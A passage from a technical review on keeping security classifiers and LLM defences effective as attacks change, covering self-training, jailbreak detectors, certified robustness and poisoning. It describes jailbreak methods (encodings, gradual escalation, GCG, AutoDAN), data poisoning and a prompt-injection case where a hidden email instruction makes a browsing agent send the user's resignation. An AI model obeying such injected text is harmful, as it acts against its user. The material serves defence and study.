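Here, d is the new input's distance from the centre, m is the median distance of the class's training examples, and b is a fixed constant. Suppose m is 2 and b is 1. A program at distance 3 scores 0.5 and one at distance 8 scores 3, so an analyst should look at the second program first. If that program is far from the centre of every known class, it may belong to a new class. *Learn to Adapt* similarly uses distances to class means, but combines the straight-line distance with a second geometric measure.

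Transcendent, another tool for malware detection, starts from the classifier's decision. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe the approach as classification with rejection, because the system withholds doubtful decisions and passes those inputs to an expert. It relies on a method called conformal evaluation, which compares a new input with known examples of the class that the classifier has assigned to it. The result is a p-value:

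p = known examples of the class at least as unusual as the new input ÷ all known examples of the class

For example, suppose the toy filter's provider sets aside 1,000 genuine emails and treats a higher score as more unusual for genuine mail. The spammer's "free prize" message with "meeting" and "report" scores 1.5, so the filter classifies it as genuine. If only 10 of the 1,000 genuine emails score 1.5 or more, the message's p-value is 0.01. A provider that holds back every message with a p-value below 0.05 would catch it. This would also hold back about 5% of genuine mail, so the cutoff depends on how much held mail the provider can review. Both methods also work only if the attack looks unusual.

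Active learning selects the examples whose labels should improve a model most, often those the model is least certain about. Alam and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Android malware by Chen, Ding and Wagner that cut labelling costs by a factor of up to eight. The study's detector, HCC, clusters examples as CADE does, but replaces CADE's reconstruction step with a classifier. Its contrastive loss works at several levels, which helps it detect changes within a class, such as a new kind of malware that still resembles other malware.

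The best rule for choosing which examples to review depends on what happens to the rest. Miller and colleagues' system treated unreviewed programs as harmless, so a review changed the training data only if the reviewer found malware. The researchers therefore sent the most suspicious of the undecided programs for review instead of the most uncertain ones. With the same 80 reviews a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, their full set of techniques caught 17 percentage points more malware than ordinary uncertainty sampling.

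### Retraining malware detectors without new labels

Self-training avoids waiting for experts by retraining the model on labels it assigned itself, often called pseudo-labels. It usually accepts a label only if the model's confidence is above a fixed threshold. Alam and colleagues found that this works poorly for malware. Malicious programs change more than harmless ones, so the model becomes less confident about malware over time. A single threshold then adds many harmless programs to the training data and leaves out much of the new malware.

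Their method, ADAPT, has a separate threshold for each class and adjusts it every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average covers all the new programs the model has placed in that class, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves. If the base threshold for malware is 0.9, the average confidence has fallen to 0.7 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.8. The model can then learn from malware it would otherwise have excluded.

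ADAPT also takes two precautions against wrong labels. It creates extra training examples by swapping some features between programs of the same class, and after the first round of training it keeps a new example only if the current model still assigns it the same label. It also uses mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels and makes the model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right.

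Alam and colleagues compared ADAPT with models that nobody updated and with models retrained on correct labels. The table gives averages over the months of each test:

| Test data and type of model | Malware missed, no updates | Malware missed, ADAPT | Malware missed, correct labels | Harmless flagged, no updates | Harmless flagged, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 2020–2021, decision trees | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% | 0.24% |
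| Android 2013–2018, decision trees | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% | 2.26% |
| Android 2013–2018, neural network | 49.9% | 29.4% | 14.4% | 1.67% | 0.81% |
| Windows 2018, decision trees | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% | 4.45% |
| Windows 2020, decision trees | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% | 0.24% |

On the newer Android data, ADAPT closed a little over a third of the gap in missed malware between a model that was never updated and one updated with correct labels, but it still missed more than half the malware. On the 2018 Windows data, it missed less malware than the model with correct labels, probably because that model lacked ADAPT's extra training examples. Self-training is therefore useful while the defender waits for labels, but it could not replace them where drift was severe. ADAPT also relied on some new labels, because the researchers used labelled data from later periods to choose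 its settings for all but the 2018 Windows data.

Some other self-training methods came close to ADAPT on several collections, but two did far worse on some of them. When a model trains on its own mistake, it can become more confident in that mistake and repeat it in the next round, which Alam and colleagues call self-poisoning. On the 2018 Windows data, a self-updating random forest flagged 91.8% of harmless programs as malicious, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary random forest that was never updated. An improved version of DroidEvolver, an earlier Android system, flagged 24.9%. Neither method reused the original labelled data when updating, while ADAPT included it in every round. Keeping that data may be an important safeguard, though the methods also differed in other ways.

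### Self-training against jailbreaks

Self-training has had its clearest success against jailbreaks. Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals can be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can instead use a smaller detector to check each prompt before it reaches the model, and retrain only the detector.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

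The other 3,000 or so came from a simulation. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and drew ten at random for every day of the period. About half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each one.

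They trained a detector on the first month of data, using a language model with 3 billion parameters. When they left it unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then compared it with detectors retrained every week:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
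| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% without any new human labels. It did as well as retraining with a correct label for every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. As long as next week's jailbreaks look much like this week's, the current detector labels nearly all of them correctly, and retraining on those labels prepares it for the week after.

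The results were worse when the detector started with less data. With one week of initial data and a false positive rate of 0.3%, the fixed detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. Weekly self-training raised this to 97.3% and monthly self-training to 95.6%, while self-training every two months did not improve it. Jailbreaks change more during a long gap between updates, so the old detector mislabels more of them. Weekly retraining on correct labels still caught 99.8%. With a month of initial data, monthly retraining was as good as weekly retraining in the final month of the test.

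Retraining the detector each week on only the most uncertain half of the new prompts also backfired. The retrained detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the fixed detector. Active learning favours uncertain examples because an expert will correct the model's mistakes. In self-training, the model learns from its own uncorrected labels, which are most likely to be wrong for the uncertain examples.

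These results probably make self-training look easier than it would be in practice. Three quarters of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from the same 76 texts, so after a detector learns one, close copies keep appearing for weeks. Piet and colleagues also included only human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message and can carry any harmful request.

More importantly, the tests were based on the assumption that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to get past it. The people who posted on JailbreakChat were trying to fool chatbots, not a detector built later. The tests therefore show that frequent updates can keep up with jailbreaks that change for other reasons, but not how the detector would perform against an adaptive attacker, who would look for prompts it misses and might also try to influence its next round of training.

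### Finding jailbreaks that look unfamiliar

If a new jailbreak looks nothing like the old ones, a self-trained detector may label it harmless and learn the wrong lesson. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a language model. It works in several steps:

1. It keeps only the prompts that led to an answer flagged as harmful by an automated moderation tool.
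2. A language model separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful request that came with it.
3. The system attaches the possible jailbreak to ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

The different types of harm matter because some prompts produce harmful answers without being general jailbreaks. For example, a long story written to get one particular answer will tend to produce the same type of harm whatever request the system attaches.

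At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the self-trained detector did. But it caught far more prompts from two automated attacks that did not appear in the training data. Active monitoring caught 79% of the successful prompts from GCG, which uses gradients to find strings of text that make a model comply, while the self-trained detector caught 14%. For the other attack, AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%.

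Active monitoring cannot prevent the first harmful answer, because it detects an attack from that answer. It is more useful as the first step of the update cycle, where it can alert analysts to a new kind of attack so they can add examples of it to the detector's training data.

### Learning from a single observed jailbreak

A defender responding within hours may have only one or two examples of a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether so few examples could be enough. They noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest fixed defences for language models within hours of release, and proposed that developers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

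Peng and colleagues' method, jailbreak proliferation, uses a language model to turn each observed jailbreak into many similar ones. The model first summarises how the example works, then writes a new version for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each type of attack and used the results, together with harmless prompts, to train a guard model that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot.

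They tested six types of attack on three chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. One type encodes the harmful request, and another leads up to it gradually over a conversation. Each type had a variant that was not in the defence's training data. The encoding attack, for instance, used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes in its original form and Morse code in the variant.

With one observed example of each attack type, the defence cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on the variants. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of generated ones.

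The choice of defence also mattered. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the observed jailbreaks and similar ones generated from them. The rules worked well against attacks of the same form but considerably less well against the variants. This fits Kantchelian and colleagues' proposal to use lists for known items and a trained model for variants.

The experiment measured how many examples a defence needs, but finding the first one could take much longer than retraining. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them to users. They also prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker tested the updated guard and tried again. The results show that a defence can generalise from one jailbreak to planned variations of it, which is easier than stopping an attacker who studies the new defence.

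Peng and colleagues also recognised that a fast response helps only if early failures do little harm. A developer can tolerate a few jailbreaks that produce insults while it prepares an update, but not one that could help somebody cause a disaster. Speed helps more if the attacker needs a long series of answers, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for something dangerous.

### Searching for attacks before criminals use them

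A developer can shorten the delay further by looking for new attacks itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a process for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Prompt injection is a particular concern because the agent reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it makes more of them. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and respond. The attacking model can then revise the instruction several times before choosing a final version. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage in finding attacks.

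In one example, the attacking model wrote an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the search finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and can also change its monitoring or other safeguards. The company can apply the same process to techniques it sees outside attackers use. By December 2025, it had released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users.

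OpenAI uses its own model to find weaknesses, which strengthens the case for speed because the defender no longer has to wait for a victim. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after its update, so its account shows that the process can find and repair weaknesses without showing how much safer users became. The company also cannot know whether outside attackers will find the same weaknesses as its model. It expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

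### False alarms and copies that updates do not reach

Every update can also change which harmless inputs a model blocks. A chatbot that receives a million harmless prompts a day will block 1,000 of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. Piet and colleagues used active monitoring to correct the prompts that their self-trained detector had passed as harmless. This raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 99.8% to 99.9%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks, most services that blocked prompts on that basis would lose more than they gained.

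Updates raised false alarms in some tests and lowered them in others. With ADAPT, false alarms fell for one of the three models tested on the newer Android data and rose for the other two. On the older data, they more than doubled for one model and roughly halved for another. Peng and colleagues set the cutoff of their retrained guard to keep refusals close to their previous level, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. The test may somewhat understate that increase, because the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection.

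An operator can reduce the risk by running each new model on recent harmless inputs, especially new software, before deploying it. When Miller and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of harmless programs overall, it flagged 2% of those that were new to it. A check that takes a few hours adds little to a weekly update cycle but could become the slowest part of a daily one.

Fast updates also depend on the developer's control over the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the detector once and protect every user. If people have downloaded the model, they can keep the old version, and anyone who wants harmful answers can run it without the detector. An antivirus program on a computer that rarely connects to the internet can also go out of date, although its owner usually wants the update.

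Such copies may go without the update indefinitely, however quickly the developer works. Attackers can also use an old copy to prepare transfer attacks on the current version. These attacks may work if the developer changed only part of the model.

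## The case for protection that does not depend on updates

A copy that never receives updates must already have adequate protection when it is released. Some researchers therefore look for defences that work against attacks nobody has seen yet. The developer specifies which changes an attacker could make to an input and builds the model to withstand all of them. For example, the developer of the toy filter might assume that spammers can add any words but must keep the ones that advertise the prize. A filter that is secure under this assumption stays secure for as long as the assumption is true.

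### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely used method of this kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as a min-max problem, in which the developer minimises the greatest harm an attacker can do:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here, θ stands for the model's weights and δ for a change to the input x. The loss L rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct answer y. S is the set of changes the developer expects attackers to be able to make. For images, S often contains every change that moves no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

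The maximum inside the brackets is the problem the attacker has to solve. Developers usually approach it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back inside S if the step went too far, and repeats this several times. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input and repeats the whole process with the next examples.

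In the toy filter, suppose S allows a spammer to add "meeting", "report" or both. The worst case for "free prize" is adding both, which lowers the score to 1.5. Before any spammer discovers this trick, the developer can set both words' weights to -1.5, so that the worst version scores exactly 2 and the filter blocks it.

The developer in the toy example can check every allowed change because there are only three. An image has too many to check, so PGD searches for a harmful change and may miss the worst one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a developer can usually say only that a particular attack failed to fool an adversarially trained model. Harmful changes may still exist if the attack failed because the model's gradients gave it no useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking. According to *Auto-ART*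 (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and found that most were more than 10 percentage points less robust than claimed.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used AutoAttack results to compare 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger images in 1,000 classes. The table gives averages:

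| Images and largest change to any colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 out of 255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 out of 255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

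Both gaps are in accuracy on unaltered images. The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces this accuracy, because the best ordinary models also tend to have stronger designs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack. Years of work have produced models that resist most small changes, but an attacker who can choose among several images will soon find one that works.

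Changes outside S are a separate problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites findings that rotating or shifting a picture can fool leading classifiers, and that changing its hue and saturation can reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. These edits change many colour values by more than 8, but a person would still recognise the object.

### Proving that small changes cannot matter

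A developer who wants more than a failed attack as evidence needs a proof that no change in S alters the model's answer. Cohen and colleagues provide one for a method called randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change shorter than R can alter the result:

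R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. When an attacker alters the image, every copy moves by the same amount. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the classifier's answers cannot differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier the move would affect most. With two classes and the numbers above, that classifier's chance of giving the original answer after a change of length d is Φ(1.28 − d ÷ 0.5). That chance falls from 90% to 75% at a length of 0.3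 and reaches 50% at 0.64. The proof holds however the classifier works and however the attacker found the change.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value, with the values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 16 out of 255 to each of 100 colour values. Raising every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one step out of 255 brightens it slightly, but that change has a length of 1.52 and falls outside the radius. The proof then no longer applies, although a viewer wouldn't notice the difference and the classifier would probably still be right.

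The system also has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies. Even if all 200 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is only 0.966, so with σ at 0.5 the system can't certify a radius above 0.91. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to records of network traffic. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the system both classifies correctly and can prove safe within a given radius, ranged from 59% to 82%. Transfer attacks failed on at least 91% of the inputs that the system had classified correctly before the attack. The conservative estimate of pA partly explains why the certified figures are lower.

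Running a classifier hundreds of times per input is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid noise by building a network whose output can never change by more than the input does. A single run is then enough to calculate a safe radius from the winning answer's lead over the runner-up.

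LipNeXt illustrates what exact proofs can now achieve. On CIFAR-10, its largest version classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, its best certified accuracy is 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 22.4%. Cohen and colleagues achieved 37% in 2019 with smoothing, whose guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Both figures are far below the 91% accuracy of the best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison.

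Small radii are even less useful for text. Each message in the toy filter can be written as a list of ones and zeros marking which words it contains. Since the filter only adds up weights, its safe radius for a message is the score's distance from the cutoff divided by the Euclidean length of the list of weights. For "free prize", this is (5 − 2) ÷ 4.39, or 0.68. Adding one word changes a zero to a one, which is a change of length 1, so the proof doesn't cover even one added word.

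### Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

Malware has the same difficulty, because nobody looks at a program's code to see whether it has changed. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) argues that whether a change adds or removes content matters more than its size. Attackers can easily add any amount of useless content to a program, but removing something may break the program or require its source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have.

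A monotonic classifier takes advantage of this difference. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the condition, in which x and x' are lists of feature values and f is the malware score:

if x ≤ x' in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x')

Increasing a feature's value can therefore never make a program look safer. The toy filter becomes monotonic if the developer sets the weights of "meeting" and "report" to zero. A "free prize" message then scores 5 no matter how many other words the spammer adds.

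However, the filter can no longer count anything in a message's favour. "Are you free for the meeting?" now scores 2, so the filter blocks it. The developer could raise the cutoff to 3, but the filter would then deliver "free gift", which also scores 2. Incer and colleagues, who proposed monotonic malware detectors in 2018, found that the condition reduced detection over time by about 13%.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that a monotonic classifier is secure if no change available to the attacker can lower any of its features. For example, attackers who can only add imports cannot lower the number of functions a program imports. However, attackers can lower the share of a program's text made up of a certain character by adding other text.

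They tested both kinds of feature on Windows malware with eight attacks. With 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to lower, a monotonic model built from decision trees withstood every attack, but its AUC was 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary version. With a standard set of several thousand features, many of whose values attackers can lower, the monotonic model had an AUC of 92.7%, but at least one attack succeeded on 26.5% of the malware.

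The choice of features alone gave most of the protection. With the 40 hand-picked features, an ordinary random forest, which also combines decision trees, withstood all the attacks on 98.5% of the malware and had an AUC of 94.6%. Gimenez and colleagues considered this the best compromise, although it comes without a proof.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector that reduces the drawbacks of monotonicity. A text encoder turns the name of each feature in an app into a list of numbers, and a small network uses these to score each feature on 200 scales. MalSets keeps only the highest score on each scale and adds these up with weights that are never negative. Adding features to an app can raise these highest scores but not lower them, so it cannot lower the total.

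The text encoder also lets MalSets use features that did not exist when its developers trained it. In the test data, 85% of the distinct feature names had never appeared in the training year. Detectors with a fixed list of features, like the toy filter with its four words, ignore such names.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They updated every detector each month with 400 new labels. Their attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. An attacker with full knowledge of the model fooled the ordinary version of MalSets 96.5% of the time, averaged over the months. No attack fooled the monotonic version. On unaltered apps, the F1 scores were as follows:

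| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotonic version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |
| Drebin | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |

MalSets is the best of the monotonic detectors, but it still loses nearly 10 points of F1 when nobody attacks. In another test, attackers disguised every malicious app, and the monthly retraining included the disguised apps. The ordinary version then scored 36.7%, only slightly below the monotonic version's 38.4%. The ordinary version's score fell to 30.3% when attackers also avoided the uncertain scores that would have sent an app for labelling. The monotonic version is therefore the better choice only where a large share of malware authors use such disguises.

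Every detector in the experiment received monthly updates, so the results do not show that MalSets would remain accurate without them. The experiment also left out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features.

### Limiting the effect of poisoned training data

Monotonicity gives no protection against poisoning. Herzog and colleagues note that an attacker could put malicious-looking features into harmless apps and get those apps into the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide a separate proof for this threat. It works in three steps:

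1. A fixed calculation on each training example, called a hash function, assigns it to one of many partitions.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the system returns the answer with the most votes.

A poisoned example goes into one partition only, so it can influence only one vote. At worst it takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The number of poisoned examples that the answer is certain to survive is therefore:

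safe number = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose a provider trains 250 classifiers, each on a separate partition of its training data, to sort mail into spam, genuine messages and newsletters. For one message, 150 classifiers vote for spam, 80 for genuine and 20 for newsletter. The spam result is safe against (150 − 80) ÷ 2 = 35 poisoned examples if the system breaks ties in favour of spam, because 35 could tie the vote at 115 each. Otherwise it is safe against 34. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, each alteration counts twice, as a removal and an addition, so the result is safe against 17 alterations.

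On MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi proved that at least half the test images were safe against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine. Using more partitions would increase the number of votes an attacker has to change, but each classifier would make more mistakes because it would have fewer examples to learn from. If attackers can change only labels, every classifier can still learn from all the unlabelled images, and the figure for CIFAR-10 rises to more than 300 changed labels.

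*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by dividing the data more finely and letting the classifiers share some of the pieces. Much larger gains may not be possible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, no defence can outperform partitioning by more than a constant factor, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

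*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the method also works against backdoors if the trigger would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. But it cannot stop an attacker who can supply many examples. The spammer in the toy example, who flooded the provider with "meeting", may have sent thousands of messages. Even an attacker who gets only ten examples a week into the training data would pass the safe number of 35 in the fourth week if the provider keeps its old data.

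### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to these proofs is that each covers only its stated threat model, and attackers can do something else. The monotonic toy filter is secure against any number of added words, but a spammer can evade it by writing "complimentary gift", which scores 0. Gimenez and colleagues give a similar example for malware, in which the attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, lowering the count of the first. They describe their detector as certifiably robust only if the defender correctly updates the risk analysis as attackers gain new abilities.

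Supporters of proofs can reply that a good threat model describes what attackers are able to do, which changes more slowly than what they actually do. A threat model that assumes spammers can add words still applies when they add new ones every day. A proof can also force attackers to use more expensive methods. If adding content no longer works, a criminal who rents malware has to pay somebody to rewrite it.

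This is a good answer for attacks within the threat model, but it does not make a model permanently safe. The defender still has to check whether the assumptions hold, even if a yearly review replaces weekly retraining. A proof also shows only that an answer will not change, not that it is correct. If a new malware family already looks harmless to the detector, its authors don't need to disguise it. A certified model can therefore still lose accuracy through concept drift.

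### Detection rules written by a language model

To slow that loss, a developer can base detection on things attackers rarely change. Malware authors can easily alter a file's size or text, but a program that steals passwords still has to find them and send them somewhere. Saul and colleagues built Trident on this idea. They ran Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, and gave the resulting reports to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to read.

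Gemini was a poor detector by itself. It caught 96% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. It flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. Saul and colleagues therefore asked Gemini to turn suspicious behaviour into rules that they could test. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers discarded any rule that matched one or more of 7,006 harmless programs or failed other basic checks, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour.

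The rules classify a new program as malicious if it matches more than six groups of rules, harmless if it matches none, and uncertain otherwise. Trident takes a majority vote of this result, Gemini's own classification based on the report, and the output of the decision-tree model whose decline over twelve months Saul and colleagues had measured.

Trident received no new labels, yet its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. On average, it caught 96.4% of malware and flagged 0.03% of harmless programs. A decision-tree model that the researchers retrained every month with new expert labels caught 95.8% and flagged 0.08%.

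Using behaviour does not fully explain this result, because other models trained on the same reports got worse in the last six months. Saul and colleagues suggest that Gemini's general knowledge helps it avoid relying on accidental patterns. In an earlier collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. An ordinary model would learn to treat the word as a warning sign, but a language model's general knowledge includes the fact that Spotify is a music service.

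A less encouraging explanation is that Gemini may have read about the later malware families before it wrote any rules. The malware dates from 2019 and 2020, while Gemini's training data run to January 2025, so it was not really an old model facing new attacks. To check whether Gemini had simply memorised the programs, Saul and colleagues repeated the experiment with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of the test programs, close to the 94.2% that the original rules had caught on their own. Memorisation is therefore unlikely, but both the rules and the test came from 2026 malware, so the check shows little about how well the rules work as they age. Testing that would require using rules written today on malware that appears a year from now.

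Trident also needs a sandbox report for every program, which can take five minutes or more to produce. Most of the malware the rules missed had short reports, often because the program had crashed or had detected the sandbox and done nothing suspicious. As in the other tests on archived malware, none of the malware writers had tried to get around the detector. An attacker who knew about Trident might hide instructions to Gemini in file names or other text that ends up in the report.

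### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Prompt injection of this kind has led security specialists to a different form of lasting protection. They assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and they design the rest of the system so that this does little harm.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this approach in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

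A language model does not separate the developer's instructions from outside material. It receives both as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, nothing in the model's design marks those instructions as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to the developer's instructions or by putting labels around outside material. But David C, like OpenAI, expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and warns against filters that look for known phrases.

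The NCSC advises treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. Developers should therefore limit those powers with ordinary software whose behaviour does not depend on the model. One simple rule is to give a model that reads somebody's material no more privileges than that person has. A stranger cannot send messages from a user's account, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

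This rule would have stopped OpenAI's Atlas agent from sending the user's resignation, however the attacker had worded the hidden instruction and even if the agent had treated it as genuine. But it would also have stopped the agent from sending the out-of-office reply that the user wanted.

A more flexible design keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data throughout a task. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach. David C cites their work as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design. If the agent in the resignation case had to set its list of steps from the user's request before opening any email, nothing in an email could add a step. The list would include writing an out-of-office reply but not writing to the chief executive.

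Even with such a design, a hidden instruction could change the wording of the reply, because the agent uses the emails to write it. The design also makes the agent less useful for tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. If a user says "do whatever my manager asks in her latest email", the agent cannot list the steps in advance. It has to refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or trust the email. Asking for approval is the safest way to keep the feature, but users who have to approve dozens of steps may stop reading them.

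Developers also have to adjust the limits as the system changes. An agent that can only read a calendar does little harm when an attacker fools it, but the same agent becomes dangerous if the developer later connects it to a bank account without reviewing its permissions. David C recommends recording what the model does and watching for failed attempts to use its tools, since attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack. He also advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

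## The case that updating gives attackers a way in

Attackers can corrupt a model that retrains on the inputs it receives, as the spammer did to the toy filter by flooding it with the word "meeting". Researchers who study this danger mostly look for ways to make updates safer, and do not recommend giving them up.

That spammer had to put the word into 40% of the spam to make the word count against genuine mail. Real filters use many thousands of words, most of them rare, and an attacker can do similar damage with far fewer messages.

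### Poisoning a spam filter with 1% of its training mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation correctly labels every attack email as spam.

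SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of genuine mail with the word)

It adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen, then combines the scores of the words that most strongly indicate spam or genuine mail into an overall score for the message. By default, it classifies a message as spam if the score is above 0.9, as genuine if it is 0.15 or below, and as "unsure" in between.

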